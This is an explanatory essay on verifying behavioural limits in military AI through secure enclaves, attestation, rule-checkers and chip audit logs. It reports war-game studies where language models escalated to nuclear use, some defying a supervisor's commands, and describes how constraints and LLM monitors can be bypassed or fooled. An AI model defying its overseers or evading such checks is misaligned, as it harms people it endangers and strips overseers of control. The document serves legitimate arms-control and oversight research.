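# Verifying behavioural constraints in military AI with secure enclaves and chip audit logs

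## What would be verified, and why is a promise not enough?

In arms control, verification means finding out whether another state keeps to an agreement. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, propose targets and task drones, and some governments have declared that a human stays in charge of these systems. A rival government cannot easily tell whether this is true. One proposal would make such limits a standard component of military AI, called a *constraint layer*, and let an international body inspect it using security features in the chips. The constraint layer is whatever part of the system limits what it may do, whether developers train it into the AI model, add it as software around the model or build it in as a hardware lock.

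In any such check, the *prover* is the state that claims to comply, and the *verifier* is the state or international body that checks the claim. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, describes an ideal scheme as one that demonstrates compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. The second condition is hard to meet for weapons, because a prover that opens its targeting software to inspection may also show a rival how to defeat it.

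### A claim about a human decision

Suppose state A announces that its targeting system never releases a weapon without a human decision. Specialists call this arrangement "human in the loop". *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026), a policy paper for the German think tank Centrum für Europäische Politik, defines the term to mean that a human must approve or select each of the system's outputs before it is acted on. The paper notes that the United States, Israel and Ukraine have at least declared that their military AI works this way. In the American Maven Smart System, which helps operators identify and strike targets, a supervisor can approve or refuse every target the software proposes.

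A's announcement makes four claims: that the software contains a step that blocks the weapon until an approval arrives, that this step is present in the copies A's forces use as well as the one A shows to visitors, that no other route to the weapon bypasses it, and that the person who approves is really deciding. Inspecting chips and software can help verify the first three, but it reveals very little about the judgement behind each approval. Küsters and Conradie cite a report in *The Guardian* that the stated goal for Maven by 2024 was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds for each person at a screen. An operator working at that pace would still satisfy the rule as A has worded it.

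### Why the announcement alone changes nothing

A's rival, B, has to decide whether to keep its own human approval step, which slows it down in battle. B has heard A's announcement, but A would make the same announcement even if it had no such step, since A loses nothing by making it and B cannot check it. Game theorists call such a message *cheap talk*, a term for which Küsters and Conradie cite a 1996 article by the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same outcome. Two ships' captains who agree by radio to pass on the left have no reason to lie, but military rivals often do.

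A little arithmetic shows what is missing. Let *p* be the probability that B gives to A's compliance before it receives any signal, *a* the chance that a compliant state would send the signal, and *b* the chance that a cheating state would send it. After the signal, B's estimate should be

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

With an announcement, *a* and *b* both equal 1 and the formula returns *p*, so B learns nothing. B can learn more from an inspection. In an invented example, a compliant state passes 95 percent of the time and a cheating state passes 20 percent of the time. If B began at even odds, a pass raises its estimate that the state is compliant to about 83 percent. Küsters and Conradie call it a *pooling equilibrium* when compliant and non-compliant states send signals that look alike. They regard this as a danger for every kind of AI verification, since a state can stage a test or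 manipulate a measurement. An imperfect check is enough for them if it distinguishes the two kinds of state often enough that cheating is not worth the risk.

The promise is easy to make but harder to keep. If A is sincere, its forces bear the delay of human review while B's forces bear none, and B has no new reason to change its conduct. Küsters and Conradie do not think this justifies dropping A's limits, because the laws of war bind a state whatever its enemy does, and a mistaken strike also wastes munitions and loses the attacker international support. They argue more narrowly that restraint nobody can verify gives the other side no grounds for restraint, and that it is politically fragile at home, where opponents can present it as a one-sided handicap.

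### What inspectors could measure in 1989

Adversaries have solved a problem like this before. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to give up their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with a range of 10,500 kilometres. *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, explains that the Soviet Union intended to convert some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and that American negotiators feared the sealed canisters in which SS-25s travelled on their launchers might conceal SS-20s.

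Inspectors could tell the two missiles apart by the fast neutrons from their warheads, which pass through the canister wall. An SS-25 carried one nuclear warhead and an SS-20 carried three, so their neutron patterns differed. In the summer of 1989, an American team visited two Soviet bases, one for each missile, and took benchmark readings that its Soviet escorts confirmed on the spot. At a converted base, inspectors then took neutron readings outside the canisters while their hosts watched, and both sides recorded the data. If a reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark, the missile was cleared. Otherwise, the hosts had to open the canister. Whatever the readings were, the inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened.

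The wide tolerance was acceptable because the measurement only had to show whether the canister held one warhead or three. It revealed little else. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes the measurement as the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with the weapons' nuclear components.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares this episode with the problem of military AI. Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another American government laboratory, argue that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can independently validate against an objective standard. They argue that nobody has a comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens.

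A modern AI model consists of a program and a very large file of numbers, the *weights*, which determine how the program turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights, and further training, known as fine-tuning, alters them. Küsters and Conradie point out that two systems can therefore have identical chips and code but radically different constraints. If one refused to propose a strike on a hospital and the other proposed it, an inspector who counted every chip and read every line of code would find no difference between them.

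A verifier with access to both files of weights could establish that they differ, but predicting how the difference would affect the model's behaviour in battle is harder. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, present techniques for understanding the inner workings of advanced models are inadequate for reliable verification to other parties. So there is no AI equivalent of the 1989 benchmark, at least for limits that exist only in the weights. A limit outside the model, such as a short program that holds back the release command until an approval arrives, is easier to examine because experts can read it.

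### The proposal and its two admitted weaknesses

Küsters and Conradie set out four ways to reach limits that rivals could verify. In the first, developers would publish the results of standard tests that try to provoke a model into bad behaviour in military scenarios. The second is control over the supply of advanced chips. In the third, states would report targeting errors that involve AI, much as the American and Soviet navies notified each other of dangerous encounters at sea under a 1972 agreement. None of these three verifies the constraint itself. A state can stage a test, chip controls limit how much AI a state can build but don't show how it behaves, and an incident report comes after the damage.

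The fourth pathway would require military AI systems to include a standardised constraint layer, and a designated third party would audit the systems to check that the layer is present and intact. Küsters and Conradie compare this auditor to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. They name secure enclaves and audit logs in AI chips as a possible technical foundation.

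They call the fourth pathway the most technically speculative of the four and name two weaknesses: a state could disable the constraint layer after the audit, and no international institution yet has the technical expertise for a meaningful audit. All four pathways are also limited because no authority above states can enforce the rules, so compliance depends on reciprocity and reputation, which may count for little in an acute conflict. Even so, they write that the fourth pathway is "in essence, what a strong verification regime would require in practice". The whole proposal takes up one paragraph, and they omit it from the mechanisms to pursue in their conclusion, where they list the other three. They do keep one part of it in their recommendations to the European Union, where they suggest tamper-proof targeting logs as a minimum condition for lawful use.

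Four technical terms carry the hardware side of the idea:

- A *secure enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor. It runs code that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter.
- *Attestation* is a signed statement from a chip that identifies the software it has loaded. The chip signs with a secret key that it holds internally, so that a distant verifier can tell a genuine statement from a forgery.
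- A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. If any bit of the file changes, so does the hash, and nobody can rebuild the file from it.
- An *audit log* is a record of what a system did, in a form that exposes later changes or deletions.

Küsters and Conradie do not say how these parts would fit together. In a plausible version for A's case, experts from both sides would examine the constraint layer and record its hash. When A's targeting computer starts up, it loads the layer into an enclave. The chip then computes the hash of the loaded layer, signs the result and sends it to the verifier. A match with the recorded hash indicates that the agreed layer is running on that chip, and the verifier need not see anything else on the machine. The log then records each approval and each weapon release for later comparison. The scheme depends on the chip's signing key staying secret, since anyone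 who extracts it can sign whatever they like.

### Where the hardware idea comes from

For this foundation Küsters and Conradie cite two works. Neither contains a plan for a constraint layer in weapons.

The older report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), was written by researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. It examines how AI developers could back up their public claims with evidence, and describes enclaves as a way to support claims about privacy and security that software alone cannot support. At the time, enclaves existed only on general-purpose processors, not on the specialised chips that run the largest AI models. Each new chip design would need fresh investment, and some might need a different kind of protection. Enclaves might slow training only modestly. In one test the report cites, a pass through the training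 data for a small image classifier took 12.9 minutes inside an enclave and 12.3 minutes outside it, though accuracy fell from 92.4 to 90.8 percent. The report also notes that researchers had already broken some of the assumptions on which enclaves rely. It recommends that industry and academia develop hardware security features for AI chips.

This report offers weaker support for the audit logs. Brundage and colleagues discuss audit trails as a software mechanism, comparable to an aircraft's flight recorder, and do not place them in the chip. They observe that inspectors can count and track chips because, unlike code and data, chips are physical objects. But they call their discussion of arms control exploratory and say it is unclear what hardware-based verification would look like for military AI, or how feasible it would be. They also remark that a system's narrow properties are easier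 to verify than its broad ones, which tend to matter more to society. Applied to A's announcement, this means it would be easier to verify that the approval step is loaded than that a human decides.

The second work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that argues for an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in March, is an informal digest of a much longer report from November 2024, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The *Summary* is about AI development and covers three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that nobody is using them for very large training runs, and making sure that a model under test is the real one.

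On hardware, though, MIRI comes closer to what Küsters and Conradie need. Data centres could log their chips' activity for later audit, and a second, simpler computer attached to each chip could do the monitoring. Scher and Thiergart describe a check in which an enclave hashes the model's code and weights, the chip signs the hash, and an inspector compares the hash from the test with the hash from deployment. They rated this as feasible within one to four years. Some AI chips already had enclaves by 2024, which NVIDIA sells as "Confidential Computing", but Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and MIRI repeated that doubt in 2026. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for hardware verification between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

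Matching hashes establishes which model is running, but A's claim is about what the model will do. Scher and Thiergart discuss such claims only briefly, and one of their examples is a ban on military first strikes by AI systems. They list three possible methods, which are proving mathematically that the model behaves safely, training it to follow agreed rules, and removing dangerous capabilities. They say that none of these is technologically mature and that each would also require proof that the deployed model is the one that went through the agreed training. They advise against relying on current tests of the finished model to verify such claims, because the tests cannot establish what a model is inclined to do and a developer can corrupt them.

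A targeting system may also run on a drone or a vehicle near the front rather than in a data centre. Scher and Thiergart's most promising way of monitoring every running copy of a model is to keep its weights in a few closely watched data centres, and they want those centres built away from sensitive military sites so that inspectors can enter without seeing military secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds workable approaches for some international agreements on AI, including one that relies on special verification hardware in data centres, but it singles out detailed regulation of AI in mobile devices such as weapons as facing severe political challenges.

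## What is a constraint layer, and which limits can a machine check?

State A could build its human-approval rule into its targeting system at several points. Suppose the system uses a language model, which takes in orders and sensor reports as text and produces text in reply. Surrounding software turns some of that text into commands, such as moving a drone or passing a target to a missile battery. Engineers call these commands *tool calls*. A model that pursues a goal through a series of tool calls is called an *agent*.

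Armed forces are already buying AI agents for command and control, the work of directing forces in the field. In June 2026 the US Department of War, also known as the Department of Defense, launched Agent Network, whose agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions about the system under test that the practices rely on. They concluded that agents weaken all eight.

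### Four places for a limit

Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests. The tendency to refuse is then stored in the model's weights, but no single line of the weights file contains the rule. An auditor can hash the file to identify the model, and can test which requests it refuses. As Richard and colleagues point out, developers themselves mostly judge a model by its responses to selected inputs, and some failures appear only after deployment. Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the refusals away, but this changes the hash, so an auditor with access to the deployed file would notice.

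A filter is a separate program that reads the model's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever it classes as forbidden. Some filters are lists of words or patterns, which an auditor can read. Others are AI models, which an auditor can only hash and test, as with the main model. An operator who controls the machine can easily switch a filter off or route requests around it without changing the main model's hash, so the auditor also has to check the filter and the software that connects it to the model.

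Filters that rely on AI have a further weakness. Richard and colleagues discuss language models that judge an agent's conduct from the record of its steps. The judges' verdicts changed when testers reworded the instructions without altering their meaning. In one study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 percent. Richard and colleagues recommend such judges for exploration and for sorting cases, but advise against certifying a system on their verdicts. A filter built from the same kind of model probably shares this weakness, and an enemy would have a strong reason to exploit it.

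A rule-checker is an ordinary program that runs where the model's output becomes a tool call. It compares each proposed command with written rules and blocks any command that breaks them. Richard and colleagues call these rules *executable constraints*. In one approach, testers write the rules in a special-purpose language, for example to specify which classes of action need prior authorisation. In another, engineers prove mathematically before deployment that the policy has the properties they want, so at run time the program only has to compare each action with it. The trials so far cover a narrow range of operating conditions.

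Of the software limits, the rule-checker is the most useful to an auditor, because experts can read it. A's engineers could still replace it, like any other software, so the auditor would also need attestation of what is running. The rule-checker can also block only the commands that pass through it. Agents can gain new tools after certification, so it is safer for the rule-checker to refuse every command it does not recognise.

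The last place for a limit is a hardware lock, such as a circuit that keeps the weapon's release line disconnected until an officer inserts a physical key. An auditor can trace the wiring, try to trigger a release without the key and take sample units apart. A owns the weapons and so has all the access it needs to defeat the lock, but its technicians would have to work on each weapon by hand, whereas one software update can reach a whole fleet.

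A more elaborate device would protect the AI chip instead of the weapon. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip into a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a *guarantee processor*. This processor would monitor all data entering and leaving the AI chip and could enforce rules on its use. An attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the secret keys. The paper suggests, more speculatively, that a drone could use the device to prove which behaviour constraints it carries. It calls ensuring that nobody can swap the device out in a conflict "a very difficult problem". The device would also monitor only its own chip's traffic, so it could not block a release command that A sent from another computer.

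The limits that are easiest to inspect use the least information about the situation. A lock detects only whether someone has turned a key, not what the target is. A trained model may recognise a red cross on a roof, but nobody can prove that it will never attack a building marked with one. A constraint layer for A's system would probably need more than one kind of limit.

### A rule that a program can check

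One possible rule is "No release unless a named human signed for this target, in this area, within 60 seconds." An officer's approval would contain their identity, a target number, the boundary of an area and the time. The officer signs it with a card, which combines the text with a secret number, called a private key, to produce a digital signature. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the signature came from that card and that nobody has changed the text since.

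When the agent proposes a release, the rule-checker makes four comparisons.

| Part of the rule | What the program compares | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A named human signed | The signature with the public keys of authorised officers | The officer, and nobody else, used the card |
| For this target | The target number in the approval with the one in the release command | The tracking software has kept the number on the same object |
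| In this area | The target's coordinates with the approved boundary | The sensors and navigation are accurate |
| Within 60 seconds | The time of signing with the time now | The clock is right |

The last comparison is 0 ≤ *t* − *s* ≤ 60, where *s* is the time of signing and *t* the time of the proposed release, both in seconds. An officer who signs at 14:00:00 has authorised a release at 14:00:45 but not one at 14:01:05. The program blocks the release unless all four comparisons succeed. None of them requires judgement, and experts from A and B could work through every case that the code allows.

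Writing the rule as a program also exposes gaps in the sentence. It would let the system use one signature for ten missiles within the same minute, so the programmers would have to make each approval valid only once. The sentence limits the time from signature to launch, but not from launch to impact. If the missile flies for four minutes, the officer's information may be almost five minutes old when it strikes, and a bus may have stopped beside the target by then.

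The rule "no disproportionate attack" cannot be broken down in this way. The laws of war prohibit an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. To check this, a program would need estimates of both and a threshold for "excessive". States have not agreed on a unit for military advantage or on how to weigh it against lives. An AI model could produce these numbers, but the auditor would then again have to test a model's judgement.

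A could substitute a rule that a program can check, such as requiring a general to sign if the system estimates that more than ten civilians are in the blast area. This would be a useful safeguard, but it wouldn't determine whether an attack is lawful. An attack that killed five civilians to destroy an empty truck could pass the check and still be unlawful, while one that endangered twelve might be lawful if the military advantage were great enough.

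Richard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agents in general. They recommend formal rules for the outer bounds of an agent's conduct, because a mission goal in ordinary language is less specific than the property that engineers would have to prove. The makers of automated cars already declare such bounds for weather, road type and speed, and test within them. A battlefield is harder to describe in advance, partly because the enemy is trying to create conditions that nobody has described.

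### From a treaty to a ruleset

A and B would have to agree on the program as well as on the treaty. Diplomats can leave the word "attack" vague in order to reach agreement, but programmers have to define it before a rule-checker can run. If the treaty says that "a human must decide on each attack" and A launches forty drones at an airfield, the program has to count this as either one attack or forty. If one signature covers the whole group, the officer may be approving targets that nobody has looked at, but requiring forty signatures may make the operation too slow to carry out.

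Which limits a machine can check is still an open question for the guarantee-processor scheme. Most of the rules Petrie and colleagues describe concern things a chip can count or recognise, such as the amount of computing used to train a model, the chip's approximate location, or whether an operating licence has expired. They are confident that some version of the device is technically feasible, but think early versions may support only simpler rules. They also doubt that states could list in advance every worrying capability a rival's AI might have. One of their more ambitious ideas is to make a chip stop training a model that exceeds some score on a test of dangerous abilities. This would require tests that a developer cannot train the model to fail on purpose, and they describe designing such tests as a very difficult open problem.

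They deal with imperfect rules by making them changeable. The guarantee processor might have to install new firmware every three months or so, and would block the chip if it didn't. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, take a similar view of the thresholds that determine which chips the scheme covers. They regard any technical threshold as imperfect but still feasible, and want states to monitor and renegotiate it. A and B could likewise revise the 60-second limit after a year's experience.

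But someone must have the power to change the rules. In the scheme of Petrie and colleagues, that could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. If A can change the rules alone, B's inspectors learn only which rule was in force when they looked, but if B has a vote, A's rival has a say in how A's weapons work.

### Why a constraint that is present may still fail

An agreed limit may fail even when an auditor finds it in place and unaltered. Much of the evidence that trained refusals can fail comes from simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five language models act as the decision-makers of rival nations, while another model described the consequences. According to Fujimoto and Benz, all five escalated at the start to a statistically significant degree, sometimes suddenly,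 though peaceful actions were more common than escalation and violent or nuclear actions were rare. They also describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, in which some of twelve newer models launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey of research on language models, reports that the study ran 14,400 simulations and that stronger reasoning often increased the risk.

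In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated longer crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

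The models chose from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw a description of each option but not the score Payne gave it, which went up to 1,000 for all-out war. To imitate the confusion of a real crisis, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing a nuclear-level action with one that was one to three steps higher.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent of the games escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level.

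| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because an accident escalated a less severe choice. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

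The results for GPT-5.2 matter most for an auditor. It was restrained in games without a deadline, where the median of its highest step per game was 175, in the range of nuclear posturing, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games. In games with a deadline, the median was 900 and it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. It lost all its open-ended games against other models and won 75 percent of those with a deadline. Payne suggests that the restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers human raters prefer, and that this training sets a high threshold for escalation that pressure can overcome. Some restraint remained even under a deadline, since GPT-5.2 described its strikes as limited to military targets and never chose the top step itself.

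An inspector who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended scenarios would probably have called it cautious. Checking the model's hash would not have corrected that impression, because the model was the same in both kinds of game.

Payne's numbers are not predictions of what a military system would do. Payne says that 21 games are too few for robust statistical confidence in every finding. The percentages for GPT-5.2's use of tactical weapons represent one of its six games without a deadline and all eight with one. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. The scoring favours escalation, because the side that acts more forcefully gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. Payne also cannot confirm the explanation about training,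 because he has no access to OpenAI's methods.

A different test produced much less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios as multiple-choice questions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers. The model that chose nuclear use most often did so in only 1.9 percent of answers. A single answer is not comparable to a whole game, in which a model has many chances to escalate, but the contrast shows how much the results depend on the test.

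The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and the models gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the models choose nuclear options more often. The language of the question can also matter. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran all his simulations in English, and Jensen and colleagues report Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

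Because these systems vary so much, a constraint has to limit how often they break a rule rather than promise that they never will. Richard and colleagues describe contracts that require an agent to follow a rule with at least a stated probability. To be 95 percent confident that a model breaks its rule less than once in 1,000 decisions, testers need about 3,000 runs without a violation, provided that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Maven's stated goal is 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. At that pace, a system that just met this standard would break the rule about once an hour.

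Behaviour can also change while the weights stay the same. Many agents keep a memory of earlier work, and Richard and colleagues cite experiments that traced changes in an agent's behaviour to what it had stored. Test results for such an agent therefore go out of date even if nobody has updated it. Corrections also may not reach every agent. If a commander removes a target from the list, a second agent may still hold the old version. The 60-second rule helps here because an old approval expires by itself.

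A rule-checker avoids much of this variability, but it can still allow a bad strike even when it works perfectly. Agents choose which sources to consult, so they help determine what information the officer sees. If the agent has mistaken an ambulance for a missile launcher, the officer may sign in good faith, and the signature, target number, position and time will all be correct.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

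Such limits have already caused a dispute in the United States. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's Claude models to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Negotiations broke down, and on 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which allows the department to keep its products out of military contracts.

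Anthropic wanted these two exceptions in the contract. A contract term is not a constraint layer in any of the four senses, because no machine enforces it and it works only if the customer complies or a court upholds it. But the court case also concerned limits inside the model. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

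On 25 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the delivered version, ClaudeGov. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court also relied on the possibility of future software updates, and Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. So a supplier can loosen trained limits at a customer's request, and a later update could tighten them again.

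The courts have not settled the matter. In August a federal court in California struck down a parallel designation under a different statute, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, and a permanent injunction still blocks it. The designation that the Washington court upheld remains in force. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

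In a brief to the appeals court, 17 former national security officials argued that no company can keep a commitment to safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", MeriTalk reports. If the ruling stands, a supplier that builds firm limits into a military model risks losing the military as a customer.

The parties also could not easily have checked compliance with the two exceptions, even if the Pentagon had accepted them. A supplier with no access to a delivered model cannot see whether the model is choosing targets for an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon can test what Claude refuses, but it cannot read a complete list of refusals from the weights. A rival government could learn from the lawsuit that Anthropic had asked for the exceptions, but it would have no way to find out whether American weapons complied with them.

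## How would a secure enclave show that the constraints are in place?

Suppose A and B have agreed on the 60-second rule and A has installed it on a targeting server in a command post. The server holds a language model that proposes targets, a rule-checker that blocks any release without a valid approval, and a short rule file with the limits. B wants to confirm remotely that the server runs the agreed files, while A wants B to see nothing else on the machine. Attestation can satisfy both sides, provided experts have examined the files beforehand and the chip is sound.

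### From a secret key to a signed report

The manufacturer first fixes a secret key in the chip. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that this key certifies a second key, which signs the chip's reports. The manufacturer also issues a certificate vouching for the chip. Without this certificate, B would know only that some key had signed the report.

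When A switches the server on, a small program in the chip's read-only memory runs first. It hashes the next piece of software, adds the hash to a protected register and only then starts that software, which does the same for the piece after it. Engineers call this a *measured boot*. Each stage updates the register by the formula

new value = *H*(old value ‖ *H*(next file)),

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Every value depends on all the earlier ones, so software that starts late cannot erase the trace of software that started before it.

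B's verifier then sends the server a random number it has never used before, called a *nonce*. The chip puts the nonce, the register's final value and its firmware version into a report and signs it. Without the nonce, A could save a valid report on Monday, change the rule file on Tuesday and send Monday's report on Wednesday.

The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce. It also checks the firmware version, because a report from firmware with a known security hole is weak evidence. Finally, it compares the register's value with the one it calculated from the agreed hashes.

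The table shows what happens if A edits one line of the rule file so that an approval stays valid for 600 seconds instead of 60. The hashes are invented and only four characters long, whereas SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters.

| The server loads | Hash of agreed file | Register afterwards | Hash after A's edit | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 3f9a | 81c4 | 3f9a | 81c4 |
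| Operating system | b270 | 5e0d | b270 | 5e0d |
| Rule-checker | 94ce | c7a2 | 94ce | c7a2 |
| Model weights | 0d63 | 2b98 | 0d63 | 2b98 |
| Rule file | e815 | 6af1 | 47fa | d03c |

One extra zero in the rule file changes its hash completely, so the register ends at d03c instead of 6af1 and B's verifier rejects the report. If A also sends the list of file hashes, the verifier can repeat the calculation and find that only the rule file differs. If A sent the old list instead, the verifier would detect it, because that list would not produce d03c, the value the chip signed.

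The mismatch does not show what A changed. Correcting a spelling mistake in a comment would also have produced a new hash, so A and B would need a procedure for approving updates.

The timing of the hash also matters. If the rule-checker reread the rule file from disk before each decision, A could swap the file after the chip had hashed it. The attestation system in *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by hashing files only after they are in the enclave's protected memory.

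### Why someone must examine the software first

B's verifier doesn't need to see the files on A's server, because the hash is enough to show they are the agreed ones. This is useful for the model weights, which A will want to keep secret. It works less well for a short secret file, since B could guess the contents, hash each guess and look for a match. A can prevent this by adding random characters to the file.

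But a hash doesn't show whether the program works correctly. If the rule-checker mistakenly accepted expired approvals, the server would still produce a valid report for it. So before anyone records a hash, experts whom both sides trust have to read the rule-checker's source code and test it.

They also have to confirm that the program on the server came from that source code. A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into the file that the machine runs. Gloria Z points out that a hash and published source code are of little use if an auditor cannot connect the two. The best solution is a *reproducible build*, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Few projects achieve this today. Many companies rely on a trusted build service instead, but A and B would have trouble finding one that both trusted.

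The hashes must also cover everything that affects the software's behaviour. Trail of Bits, a security company that audited WhatsApp's design for private AI, stressed that omissions can create vulnerabilities, according to Gloria Z. Start-up settings can change what a program does without changing its files. A's rule-checker might, for example, have an exercise mode that logs violations without blocking them. If the operator could choose that mode with a start-up option that the hashes didn't cover, the report would be the same whether the checker was blocking violations or only logging them.

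### Loaded, used and working as intended

A valid report is direct evidence that the server has loaded the agreed software. A's announcement about human approval also depends on every release command passing through the rule-checker and on the software behaving as intended.

Loading a program does not guarantee that it runs. An attacker who controls the operating system could alter the software after start-up, so designers remove remote log-in and anything else that could change the machine's state. The same computer could also start a second enclave with a different model and no rule-checker. The first enclave's report would still be valid, because neither enclave has access to information about the other.

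A's engineers can make the chip's report stronger evidence by changing how the weapon accepts commands. At start-up, the enclave would generate a new signing key that never leaves it, and the chip would include the matching public key in its report. The missile launcher would accept only commands signed with that key, and the rule-checker would sign only commands that pass its checks. B could then infer that any command the launcher accepts has passed the rule-checker. The inspectors would still have to examine the launcher, and A could replace it after the audit.

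Attestation can show that the software on the server is the version that the experts read or tested, but it provides no evidence that the software behaves as intended. GPT-5.2 would have had the same hash in all of Payne's war games, whether or not it acted with restraint. Evidence about behaviour has to come from reading the code or testing the model.

### Experiments with attested guardrails and tests

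In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a commercial system that resembles the rule-checker in its enclave. The system is meant to let a developer prove that an AI agent runs behind a public guardrail, a filter on the agent's replies and tool calls, without revealing how the agent works. A wrapper program containing the guardrail starts inside an enclave, and the enclave hashes it. The wrapper then loads the secret agent and handles all inputs and outputs. For each reply, the enclave signs the wrapper's hash together with a hash of the question and the reply, so a user can check that the reply went through that guardrail.

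The system ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and was tested against three ways of cheating. Editing a line of the guardrail produced the wrong hash in all ten trials. The check rejected all 100 reports with one altered byte and all 100 altered replies. These results show that the implementation works, but they follow from how hashes and signatures work, and the trials did not include a skilled attacker.

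The guardrails and the agent ran 25 to 38 percent slower inside the enclave than outside it, and each report took about a tenth of a second to produce. The rented computer cost 19 cents an hour, which a defence ministry could easily afford. This was 18.5 times the price of a basic computer that could run the agent without an enclave, mainly because the rented one needed more memory.

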